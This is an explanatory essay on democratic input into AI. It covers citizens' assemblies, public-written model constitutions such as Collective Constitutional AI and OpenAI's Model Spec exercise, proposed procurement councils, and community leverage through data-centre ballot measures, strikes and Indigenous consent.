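Assemblies draft and vote at the end. In Lausanne, five groups each drafted proposals on one issue, and the whole assembly debated them and edited the text on a large screen. The Belgian participants voted separately on each of nine messages and approved them all almost unanimously.

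The last step is an official reply, and organisers do best to secure a promise of one before they start. Belgian and EU officials responded in public at a ceremony in May 2024. No government backed the Swiss assembly, so no one was obliged to reply to it.

### What the two assemblies said

The Swiss assembly summed up its view as "AI, good servant, bad master". Its 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and a label for human-made work. Members also asked for a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and for people to stay free not to use AI.

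Its proposals don't address whether anyone should build much more powerful systems, although 63 percent of the people who answered the survey beforehand were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members chose their own issues, so they could have raised the subject, but a national assembly that wants practical proposals may naturally focus on what its own government can do.

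The Belgian panel wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and wanted people involved throughout important automated decisions, not only at the end. It was surprised to learn that the EU's AI Act treated deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings) as low risk, and asked for them to be classed as high risk. It called for global agreements on AI, with Europe taking the lead. The panel also worried that a few companies had too much power, but admitted that it had not fully developed its view and asked for another panel on the question.

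Members of both assemblies became more positive about AI. In Belgium, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatened employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, although the panel's report cited a forecast that 7 percent of jobs would disappear. The EPFL AI Center also reports a statistically significant shift towards a more favourable view.

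Familiarity may have calmed people's fears, or the speakers, many of whom work with AI, may have passed on their enthusiasm. Neither set of figures includes a comparison group of similar people who read the same material at home or heard different experts, so the figures can't separate the two explanations.

### Who runs the room

This is one reason critics worry about the organisers. EPFL hosted the Swiss assembly, helped pay for it and supplied its main expert. One of the assembly's proposals asked for lasting funding for AI research and gave as examples EPFL and Apertus, a language model EPFL helped build. In Belgium, a Microsoft employee sat on the committee that oversaw the panel, and two more were among the speakers and experts consulted.

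None of this proves manipulation. In the Swiss survey, 57 percent of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 percent for technology companies, so the members might have wanted to fund EPFL anyway. The Belgian panel criticised corporate monopolies and named OpenAI, a close partner of Microsoft. Swiss members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but that score is weaker evidence than it looks, because members can notice a biased speaker much more easily than a missing argument.

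Organisers can reduce the problem by having different bodies commission, facilitate and evaluate an assembly. The British jury on embryo editing had one organisation to commission it, another to lead the facilitation, and evaluators from two universities in Australia and Belgium. Letting members call their own witnesses would also help. Someone will always write the first question, though, and this matters most when a company does it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* notes that enthusiasm for lotteries and deliberation has inspired AI companies to fund research on democracy. A company that pays for an assembly can ask it how chatbots should behave without ever asking whether the company should build the next model.

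Confident people may also dominate the discussion, as they can on juries and committees. This probably most affects the people whom quotas are meant to bring in, since a nervous member can attend for four days without influencing anything. Swiss members gave the facilitators 9.7 out of 11 for taking opposing arguments into account. In Belgium, one man agreed with a message but abstained because he felt his ability to join the debate had been very limited. One abstention among 60 people is a small number, but others may have felt the same and voted yes. Facilitators could measure speaking time by education and sex and publish the results, which would be better evidence than asking people whether they felt heard.

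### Lafont's objection

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, accepts that assemblies can deliberate well. But in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) she objects to giving them power over everyone else, which she says would require "blind deference" from the people outside. Assembly members don't answer to voters. Their claim to speak for the public is that they resemble it, but deliberation changes their minds, and the better it works, the less they resemble the people outside. The Belgian panel started with a trust score of 2.6, and it would be odd to tell Belgians who still felt that way that people like them had decided to trust AI.

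An assembly may show what the public would think if it had the time and information, as defenders often say, but this is only hypothetical consent. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies", in which randomly selected people would decide for a whole population whether companies may use its data, for instance to train AI models. Their decision would be more informed than clicking through a cookie notice. But if they agreed, strangers would have consented for a woman who objected to the use of her family photographs, and she could not vote them out.

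The usual counter-example is the jury. Nobody elects jurors, yet most people accept their right to send a defendant to prison. But jurors apply a law passed by a legislature to a single case, under a judge who can correct some of their mistakes. An assembly deciding how much extinction risk to accept would have no such law to apply.

A better answer is to let the public or its representatives keep the final decision. Irish assemblies considered same-sex marriage and abortion, and voters then settled both questions in referendums, so nobody had to defer to the assembly members. A legislature can also give an assembly a limited power that it can later take back. Under Frazier's proposal, the council would choose three model constitutions, and a company would have to adopt one to win federal contracts. If the council chose badly, Congress could abolish it.

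In surveys published in 2021, majorities of 55 to 71 percent in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom thought governments should have to carry out what assemblies recommend, according to DemocracyNext's guide. This is some evidence that people would accept such a rule, but a parliament would still have to pass it before an assembly had any right to decide.

Lafont herself favours assemblies that prompt the wider public to debate a question or challenge what officials are doing. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* (2026) suggests some jobs of this kind, such as setting limits in advance on what officials may do in an AI emergency, when there would be no time to deliberate, or reviewing afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. If the limits were advisory, elected officials would still make the decisions and answer for them, but they would have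 to explain themselves if they ignored a group of ordinary people who had studied the question.

At the global level, these answers mostly fail, because there is no world parliament to delegate power and no world electorate to vote in a referendum. Landemore and Tang's assembly partly avoids this problem because it acts as a witness, so it needs credibility rather than a right to govern. It would need that right as soon as it began deciding what pace was slow enough.

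## The case for public input into how AI models behave

Supporters of public input point out that every chatbot already follows somebody's values, because its developer has to decide whether it will write erotica or correct a user who thinks the moon landing was faked. They think the public can set those values no matter who builds the model, and that companies can start asking now, without a new law. A citizens' assembly, by contrast, needs a parliament to give it power.

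Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, give the best reasons for seeking public input through AI companies. Developers know more about their systems than regulators do and can act faster, so the public would wait longer for a say if it relied only on legislation. Companies can also consult people whom Congress doesn't represent. For example, a data worker in Nairobi could help write the rules for the model she trains.

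Ovadya and colleagues would leave most choices about an assistant to its user, but not those that affect other people. If an assistant writes persuasive political messages for one user, for example, the voters who receive them had no say in its settings.

### Values in plain sentences

Developers have long trained chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid raters compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Outsiders can't easily tell what values the model has learned, because those values come from thousands of separate choices. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaces many of those choices with a written list of principles. The model produces two answers to a prompt, an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and training makes similar answers more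 likely.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, argues that a written list of a model's values makes them much easier for the public to understand and debate. Such a list is also easier for the public to write, since proposing a sentence takes no technical skill.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an American nonprofit, tried having members of the public write a list of principles for a language model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) believed this produced the first language model fine-tuned (adjusted by further training) on principles collected from the public.

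The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They turned away anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter made sense for the experiment, but it excluded people whom AI may still affect.

Participants used Polis, an online tool on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add statements of their own. The organisers wrote the first 21 statements, and people could add their own only after casting 30 votes. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They did not deliberate or discuss the statements with each other.

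The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not do that. Many current models can send emails and operate other software, so whether they should report illegal activity is now a hard question.

The software then placed participants on a two-dimensional map according to how they had voted, and sorted people who were close together into groups. It found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. A simple count of votes would have favoured the larger group, so the organisers used Polis's measure of group-informed consensus. For each group, Polis estimates the probability that a member agrees with a statement, and it then multiplies the estimates:

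score = (A₁ + 1)/(N₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1)/(N₂ + 2)

A₁ is the number of people in the first group who agreed with the statement, and N₁ is the number who voted on it. A₂ and N₂ are the same figures for the second group. The added 1 and 2 prevent extreme estimates when few people have voted. If only one person in a group has voted and she agreed, Polis estimates two-thirds agreement instead of 100 percent.

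Suppose each group has 100 voters. A statement with 95 agreements in one group and 40 in the other scores 96/102 × 41/102, or 0.38. A statement with 65 agreements in each scores 66/102 × 66/102, or 0.42. The second statement scores higher, although fewer people agreed with it overall (130 compared with 135).

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The formula protects a minority only if its members vote differently enough from everyone else to form a group of their own. If a tenth of each group opposed a statement and everyone else agreed, the statement would score about 0.81 and go into the constitution, even if it was about blind users and all the objectors were blind.

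Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the organisers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85 percent agreement in each of the two groups. Statements that split the groups dropped out, so the public constitution gave the model less guidance on the most divisive questions. The same level of agreement also scores lower when there are more groups, so 85 percent agreement in each of five groups would score only 0.44.

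Staff merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Huang and colleagues then trained two models with the same data and settings, one on the public constitution and one on the standard constitution that Anthropic used for Claude. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and tended to describe good behaviour rather than prohibit bad behaviour.

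| | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding test (correct) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (correct) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows are Elo scores, the kind used to rank chess players, based on people's choices between the models' answers. Huang and colleagues label the final row "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it's unclear which model did better on that measure. The difference is small either way, since a lead of 22 points means winning about 53 percent of comparisons.

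The public model showed less bias than the standard one in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. It was also more willing to answer factual questions that some people find controversial. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

On political survey questions, though, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every American political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give opinions more often. The participants had asked for an impartial assistant, which is different from one that shares their politics. So a developer can't learn how people want a model to behave just by polling them about political issues.

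The experiment has two larger gaps. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model obeyed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate this. The participants also did not decide which principle should take priority when two conflict. Nearly everyone may want a chatbot to be both honest and kind, but agreeing on that doesn't settle how it should respond when a user shows it a bad poem.

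Anthropic used one clause from the exercise to train a model it released, according to Ovadya and colleagues. The rest remained research, and a small internal team wrote most of the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (Frazier and Reddie, 2026) describes that constitution as outlining an ideal character for the model. Voting on one-line statements suits a list of rules better than a description of a character, so Anthropic would probably need a different method if it asked the public again.

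### Later exercises

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is its Model Spec. In February 2025 OpenAI said that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some changes to it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more developed exercise that the company ran that summer. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

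Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to it, and the model's rankings agreed with people's about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

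The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It probably counts how often two rankings put a pair of answers in the same order, in which case random rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model may have agreed with people partly because of that training, regardless of what the Model Spec said. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec and seeing how much the agreement falls.

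Where people and the Model Spec disagreed, OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model drafted possible changes, and the company reviewed them internally. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI changed its guidelines on political content for broad audiences. OpenAI did not adopt proposals on erotica or on political content tailored to particular people. The exercise therefore changed the document that guides OpenAI's models, but OpenAI did not publish a comparison of a model's behaviour before and after.

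Anthropic reached far more people in December 2025, when it interviewed nearly 81,000 Claude users, but it did not ask them to make any decisions. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 27 percent worried about unreliable answers and 22 percent about jobs and the economy. Twelve percent complained that AI was too restricted, and 11 percent that it was too agreeable.

Those last two complaints directly concern how a model should behave, and they don't necessarily conflict, because a model can be both too cautious about medical questions and too ready to praise bad ideas. Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude, but it doesn't identify any change that resulted. Since everyone interviewed already used Claude, the study left out people who avoid AI or can't access it.

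The company reached some of those people through a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans and published the results in June (Anthropic, 2026). Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 20 percent for the federal government and 43 percent for independent experts. Anthropic did not name any model change made in response to this survey either, so one clause from the 2023 experiment is the only public contribution discussed here that anyone has traced to the training of a particular released model.

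### Levels of democracy

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale for judging such efforts, which they modelled partly on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. Arnstein's ladder ranks how much power citizens have, while the Democracy Levels focus on which parts of a decision an authority, such as a company, has handed over:

- **L0:** The authority decides alone.
- **L1:** A democratic process informs the decision. The authority chooses the question and interprets the answer.
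- **L2:** The process produces a finished decision, such as the text of a rule. It takes effect unless the authority changes or vetoes it, using a procedure or criteria that it set beforehand.
- **L3:** The decision is binding, as long as it is feasible and within the agreed subject.
- **L4:** Binding processes start automatically under agreed conditions, for instance whenever a company is about to deploy a new model.
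- **L5:** Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold these processes, and they check one another.

One company can be at different levels for different decisions. It might let the public write its model's values at L4 while keeping release decisions at L2.

Ovadya and colleagues describe Collective Constitutional AI as arguably a move from L0 to L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set rules in advance for merging, rewording and rejecting public proposals, and L3 if it had promised to adopt the result. OpenAI's 2025 exercise fits L1 more clearly because it led to a change in the Model Spec, although OpenAI chose the prompts and decided which proposals to accept. Meta's Community Forums are also at L1.

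A higher level doesn't always mean more democracy. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, makes binding decisions on individual cases. Ovadya and colleagues place these decisions at L4, but they note that the board was not designed to represent the public. So they also ask whether participants are representative and informed, whether they deliberate, whether the authority can bind itself, and whether outsiders can hold it to its promises. If a process fails these tests, giving it more power can commit everyone to a bad decision.

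Their scale doesn't settle which decisions the public should make. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for public input is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who can't reasonably opt out and the effects are large enough to justify consulting the public. Their examples include how safe a model must be before its release. Neither the 2023 experiment nor OpenAI's exercise covered that decision. Both concerned how a model should answer, and people can often change a tone they dislike in the settings. So these companies consulted the public mainly on questions where people already had some choice.

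### Who sets the questions

Critics object that developers choose what to ask and can ignore the answers. Anthropic's team wrote the opening statements, decided which suggestions were relevant and picked the cut-off. OpenAI wrote the possible answers, so participants who thought all four were wrong could say so in their comments but still had to rank them. Neither company asked participants whether it should build a more powerful model. Frazier, writing for Tech Policy Press, warns of "participation washing", where a company consults the public for appearances.

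Huang and colleagues raise a version of this objection themselves. They say their method doesn't cover a company's governance decisions and could do harm by distracting from work on them.

Developers reply that they can't responsibly promise to do whatever a small sample of people says. OpenAI's participants considered each prompt in isolation, so they had little reason to think about what would happen if millions of people asked for the same thing. Millions of persuasive messages, each tailored to its reader, could distort an election, even though one such message to one voter may be harmless. OpenAI probably had good reason to hesitate over tailored political content. Ovadya and colleagues also think that organisations need practice and that taking on too much at once can backfire.

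Outsiders can check some of the developers' work because Anthropic published the anonymized votes and statements from its experiment and OpenAI released the data from its own. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents exercises like these as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

This reply justifies keeping only a limited veto. A company worried about mass persuasion could announce beforehand that it will reject any proposal that makes mass persuasion easier and accept the rest. That would be L2, and it would let outsiders see whether the company had kept its word. OpenAI did explain that it is less likely to change the rules highest in the Model Spec's order of priority, but nobody could hold the company to a tendency.

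OpenAI could also have checked its final proposals with the participants, which it says it did not do. If it had explained its worry about tailored political messages, some participants might have changed their minds, and others might have suggested limits that OpenAI hadn't considered. Asking again would have cost little compared with training a model.

Competition makes it harder for a company to give up its veto. If the public asks for a rule that makes a chatbot less engaging, a company that follows it may lose users to one that doesn't. Ovadya and colleagues respond that losing public trust and being forcibly regulated would hurt companies more than sharing decisions would. That may be true for the industry, but one developer can benefit from other companies' good reputation without giving up any power. A rule that applies to all of them would remove that incentive.

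### A council with influence over contracts

The American government could apply such a rule through its purchases. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, proposed his council of 100 randomly selected Americans in June 2026. It would work like this:

1. Members spend three months learning about AI from materials that experts in government and industry have prepared.
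2. AI companies, nonprofits and university programmes submit model constitutions. So can members of the public who collect 100,000 electronic signatures.
3. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, analyses the submissions and checks how models trained on them behave.
4. The council selects three constitutions, which stay in force for two years. CAISI can call the council back sooner if more capable models make one of them inadequate.
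5. A company that wants federal contracts covered by the rule has to train its models on one of the three.

The proposal addresses both halves of the objection. A company that ignored the council would lose federal business, and no company would control the whole agenda, because outsiders could submit their own constitutions. On the Democracy Levels, the council would be close to L4 for government purchases, because its choices would bind buyers and a new council would take over every two years. Companies would still decide for everything else they sell.

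Frazier expects the effects to spread, because large firms and nonprofits would prefer models that meet the government's standard. But he would leave companies free to sell models trained to other standards, so a company could offer one version to federal agencies and another to everyone else. That limits the council's power over the chatbots most people use.

Companies would also keep more influence over the agenda than the proposal suggests. They know best which constitutions work in training, so the council could end up choosing among three lightly edited versions of what the companies already use. Industry experts would also help write the briefing materials. Public submissions would be the main protection, but a well-funded campaign could easily collect the required 100,000 signatures, while a group of data workers would struggle to. Public funding for a few outside drafting teams would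 help.

The federal government already uses its purchases to influence how AI models behave. An executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" directs agencies to apply principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality when they choose models. Frazier's council would move some of that influence from the president to people chosen by lot. An administration that disliked the council's choices might try to control CAISI, which would vet the submissions.

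Choosing a constitution also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In July 2026 Frazier and Reddie proposed testing behaviour more directly. Panels drawn by lot would see the facts and competing arguments, then work through sealed hypothetical cases on subjects such as policing or immigration. Models would get the same material, and a new federal commission would score how closely their decisions and reasons matched the panel's, which the 2023 experiment could not measure. Agencies would see the scores before choosing a model but could still buy one that scored badly, so the panels would have less power than Frazier's council.

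Frazier and Reddie acknowledge that the score would reward a model for copying the public's mistakes, and that companies would train their models to do well on the test. In technical fields, the panel would depend heavily on the experts who prepared the facts. On abortion or gun control, the public has no single judgement for a model to match, so Frazier and Reddie would assess whether the model could present each side's reasoning fairly.

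## The case for organised power in affected communities

A company can ignore the public comments it invites, and Congress can abolish a council it created. Many community organisers conclude that people without influence shouldn't wait for an invitation. On this view, people get a say when they can withhold something that a company or government needs, such as land, labour, data or votes.

People who can only comment are easy to overrule. In January 2026, more than 60 people spoke at a nearly six-hour city council meeting in Sioux Falls, South Dakota. Most opposed the city's first hyperscale (warehouse-sized) data centre, but the council voted for the rezoning, according to SiouxFalls.Business' *Hyperscale data center gains rezoning vote after hours of opposing testimony* (2026). The council may have had good reasons, but it faced no consequences that night for ignoring the speakers. If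 they had owned the land, the developer would have had to persuade or pay them.

In 1952 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that organised customers and workers often restrain a big company better than its competitors do, and he called this "countervailing power". The argument holds even if communities are no wiser than companies. A company that needs an organised town's land has to find out what residents want, even if they are wrong about data centres.

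### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They chose the side that limited or opposed development in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a report for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American elections.

| Kind of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
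| Full bans | 5 | Passed |
| Partial bans, such as bans on large data centres only | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Advisory questions | 9 | All went against data centres |
| Rezonings and other steps to allow data centres at particular sites | 6 | Defeated |
| Extra review of large projects (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Defeated |

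Voters passed 27 of the 41 measures and defeated 13 others that would have allowed or endorsed data centres. Thornton and Ford reported for Bloomberg that nearly all the measures had passed or were about to, confusing a win for limits on data centres with a "yes" vote. Mother Jones overstated the results when it claimed that voters outside Harwood had banned construction or halted every planned facility. Nine of the measures were advisory questions that changed no rules.

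News reports also disagreed on the number of measures. Thornton and Ford used a count of 45 from Redbud Consulting, a firm that tracked the results, while Mother Jones wrote "nearly 40" and NPR's Javaid (2026), in *From data centers to abortion*, said "more than 40". Trackers compile their lists from county offices and local news, and decide what belongs on them. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes voter-approval rules "written to stop a data center", so the firm had to judge the drafters' motives. Harwood's measure, the one exception, covered all large industrial projects, so a stricter tracker might have left it out. Ballotpedia's 41 is the best figure because its list accounts for every measure by type and result.

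*Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports Ballotpedia's count as of 13 November, when 46 of the 47 results favoured limits. On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved two measures supporting a data centre, bringing the count to 46 of 49. About 65 percent of the roughly 1,000 people who voted approved up to $55 billion in bonds, which the developer must repay, and a 65 percent cut in the data centre's property tax for 30 years. Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026) reported that the developer, Serverfarm, had given the local school district $150,000 and had already started building. Hollis, Maine, scheduled a vote on a 180-day moratorium for 8 December, and Mandan, North Dakota, scheduled one on a ban for 15 December.

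### What the measures do

Many of the bans apply only to data centres that draw 25 megawatts or more. In Mandan, the organiser Susan Beehler said her group chose that threshold because other communities' petitions had used it without provoking a big legal challenge, according to Prairie Public's *Mandan group wants data centers limited to 25 megawatts of power use* (2026). The threshold roughly separates ordinary data centres from hyperscale ones, but critics doubt that it has a clear technical basis, according to a legal article for developers in the National Law Review.

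A moratorium stops officials from issuing permits for a fixed time, usually so that they can write rules. Other measures require a later vote on each project. In Janesville, Wisconsin, voters decided by 16,779 to 9,932 that any project costing more than $450 million on two former industrial sites must win a majority at the polls, according to PJ Media's *GM Left Janesville, but Voters Want a Say in What Comes Next* (2026). City staff warned that this could scare off large investors. That risk is serious for a town with an empty car factory site to clean up, but the same veto gives residents something to bargain with.

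State law often protects projects that already have their approvals, so timing matters. Voters in Columbiana, Alabama, removed the mayor who had signed a confidentiality agreement with a data-centre company, but Inside Climate News reported that his successor could not stop the expansion.

Citizens' petitions started 31 of the 38 local ballot measures on data centres known in September, according to Byrne (2026), *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*. But officials can keep a petition off the ballot. In Independence, Missouri, the city said its charter allowed no referendum on a data centre's tax breaks, and a judge agreed, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In Mason, Michigan, petitioners challenged a data centre ordinance they thought was too weak. The council repealed it instead of holding the vote, and the mayor pointed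 out that the council could pass it again at its next meeting.

Even an advisory vote can carry a threat. Voters in Wrightstown, Wisconsin, voted 1,033 to 151 against supporting a large data centre. In NBC 26's *Village of Wrightstown voters say 'no' to data center development*, one voter said that if the village board ignored them, "we'll have to make some changes". Officials have reason to believe such a threat, because voters in Urbana, Ohio, banned data centres and recalled their mayor on the same day, according to WHIO-TV's *ELECTION 2026* (2026).

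### Harwood

On 18 August 2025 the Texas developer Applied Digital announced plans for a $3 billion data centre in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 900 people just north of Fargo. Harwood's mayor, Blake Hankey, and Fargo's mayor both signed confidentiality agreements with the company, but only Fargo added terms to protect its compliance with open-records laws, according to MinotVoice's *Harwood, Fargo mayors signed confidentiality agreements*.

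More than 100 people came to the first public meeting a week later (McDonald, *Proposed Harwood data center presentation draws opposition*, 2025). At a council hearing on 2 September, Hankey cut short a resident who was criticising the company. The council then gave the project its first approval (North Dakota Monitor, *Controversial data center moves forward in eastern North Dakota*, 2025). It gave final approval on 10 September at a special meeting, where it was not required to hear the public and chose not to. Opponents pressed signs against the windows of City Hall (Beach, 2025). By then, residents had known about the plan for 23 days. Construction began that month.

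Michael Swartz, a software engineer, led a group called Voices of Harwood that drafted a town charter amendment that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. The group finished the draft in January 2026, and in August it gathered 91 signatures in three days, more than twice the 40 it needed, according to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America, Exactly One* (2026), which relayed a report in Fortune. Swartz says the ballot text differed significantly from what his group had submitted, and he told Thornton and Ford that "even I would've voted no."

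Hankey opposed the measure as imprecise and too expensive for a small town. The regional chamber of commerce told voters the measure would cost taxpayers an extra $300,000 to $544,000. Swartz, who spent his own money on the campaign, says the chamber matched every mailing his group sent. The measure lost 325 to 105.

Supporters of the measure told the Minot Daily News that the campaign against it played a major role in its defeat (*Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*, 2026). It probably did, but people also had good reasons to vote no. Harwood expected about $1.65 million a year in property tax from the data centre, six times its total property tax income in 2024, according to Blueconomy's *Harwood, l’unica città americana che ha detto sì ai data center*. One councilman warned that if the measure passed, Applied Digital might take its site out of the town's boundaries and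 the town would lose the tax money.

Harwood's measure would not have stopped the building already under way, according to Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*, a Romanian report based on Business Insider's. MeteoWeb's *Data center, l'America vota contro i colossi tecnologici* (2026), which drew on the Washington Post, reported that later expansions would have needed review. By November 2026, then, a "yes" vote could not have kept the data centre out, but it might have cost residents the taxes. Someone who hated the project could sensibly have voted no, so NPR's description of Harwood as the only place that "approved data centers" is misleading.

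Residents had the most bargaining power before 10 September 2025, when the company still needed the land rezoned. Hankey defends the secrecy and speed by saying that the data centre would otherwise have gone to Fargo, leaving Harwood with the disruption and none of the revenue. He may be right, since Applied Digital had first considered Fargo and balked at its fees. But this is also how a developer can play two towns off against each other. If a site in one town is worth $500 million to a developer and a site in the next town is worth $480 million, the first town can ask for at most $20 million in fees and protections before the developer moves. If the towns bargain together, and the best site anywhere else is worth $380 million, they can ask for up to $120 million. The towns can't easily bargain together if both mayors have promised the developer confidentiality.

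### Labour and data

Workers can gain a say over AI by withholding their labour, and Hollywood's writers are the best-known early example. Before their contract expired in May 2023, the Writers Guild of America proposed limits on AI, and the studios offered annual meetings to discuss new technology, which would have counted as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. About 11,500 writers went on strike for 148 days and won much firmer contract terms on AI.

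Under the new contract, a studio may not treat AI output as a writer's work or use it to reduce a writer's credit. It can't require writers to use AI, and it must tell them if any material it gives them came from AI. Writers may use AI themselves if the studio agrees. The two sides did not settle whether studios could train AI on the writers' scripts. The contract binds only the studios, so it gives writers no say in what OpenAI builds.

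Video-game performers were on strike from July 2024 to June 2025 and approved a new contract in July 2025. Under it, companies need a performer's consent to make a digital replica of their voice or body, and performers can suspend that consent during a strike. Otherwise, a company with a usable replica might keep producing new material while the performer was on strike. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that the news site Politico had broken its contract with its journalists' union by introducing AI tools without the required notice and human oversight. The union could take the dispute to arbitration, an option that people merely invited to comment on the tools would not have had.

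Data workers have found this much harder. In May 2023 more than 150 people in Nairobi who had moderated content or labelled data for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form a union. Most worked for contractors, so the technology companies could say they were not the employer. Kenyan moderators therefore also went to court, and in September 2024 the country's Court of Appeal ruled that they could sue Meta, Facebook's owner, in Kenya.

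But the contractors can move the work elsewhere. Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, shut out its Kenyan workers in March 2024, and by 2025 moderators in Ghana were screening Meta posts for another contractor. In April 2025 unions from several countries met in Nairobi and launched a global alliance of content moderators. Acting together makes it harder for companies to avoid workers' demands by moving the work, and Harwood and Fargo would have done better together for the same reason.

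Communities can also withhold data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, recorded hundreds of hours of Māori speech and refused to sell the recordings to an American company because it wanted Māori people to control tools for their own language. It built its own speech-recognition system. But in 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech model trained partly on more than 1,000 hours of Māori audio from other sources. By refusing to sell, Te Hiku kept control of its own recordings, but it could not keep the language out of other companies' models.

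### Free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous peoples have the best-developed claim to refuse a project before it starts. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, says states should consult them to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before approving a project that affects their lands. Consent is free if nobody has coerced or manipulated them, prior if they are asked before officials approve the project and have time to consider it, and informed if they know what the project involves and what could go wrong. The people decide together through their own institutions, so an individual can be outvoted.

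Harwood's process would have failed this standard, since 23 days is hardly enough time to study a $3 billion project. But lawyers dispute whether the standard gives Indigenous peoples a veto. The Declaration, which is not legally binding, rules out relocating them without their consent. For most projects it calls only for states to consult them "in order to obtain" consent, which some governments read as a duty to try to get it.

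The Saami, who live in northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, helped stop a research project even though they had no legal veto over it. Harvard researchers wanted to study solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance with fine particles in the stratosphere. They planned a balloon flight for June 2021 from a space centre near Kiruna, in northern Sweden. That flight would only have tested equipment, but later ones were to release up to about two kilograms of particles.

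In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in four countries, and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to oppose the flight. They objected that the researchers had arranged it without talking to the Saami, and argued that the technology was dangerous and could weaken efforts to cut emissions. At the end of March, Harvard's advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. Harvard abandoned the experiment in 2024 without flying it.

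The Saami Council's objection went further than a vote on a building, because it opposed where the research was heading as well as the flight itself. But it succeeded partly because the project needed a site whose owner, a state company, could be embarrassed. A start-up called Make Sunsets later released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking anyone, and the Mexican government then announced a ban. Refusals also affect people elsewhere. Delaying research might harm a farmer in Bangladesh if geoengineering could protect her from lethal heat. She had no part in the Saami Council's decision or in Harvard's, so her interests are a reason to ask more people rather than to ignore the Saami.

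### Does a local veto only move the problem?

A town that refuses a data centre doesn't stop a company from training its model elsewhere, and the voters may never have meant to stop the model. Many worried about electricity bills, water and noise. Mark Kerkvliet, who backed Harwood's data centre after checking that it wouldn't raise his bills, said he did so because it was good for the town, not because he liked AI.

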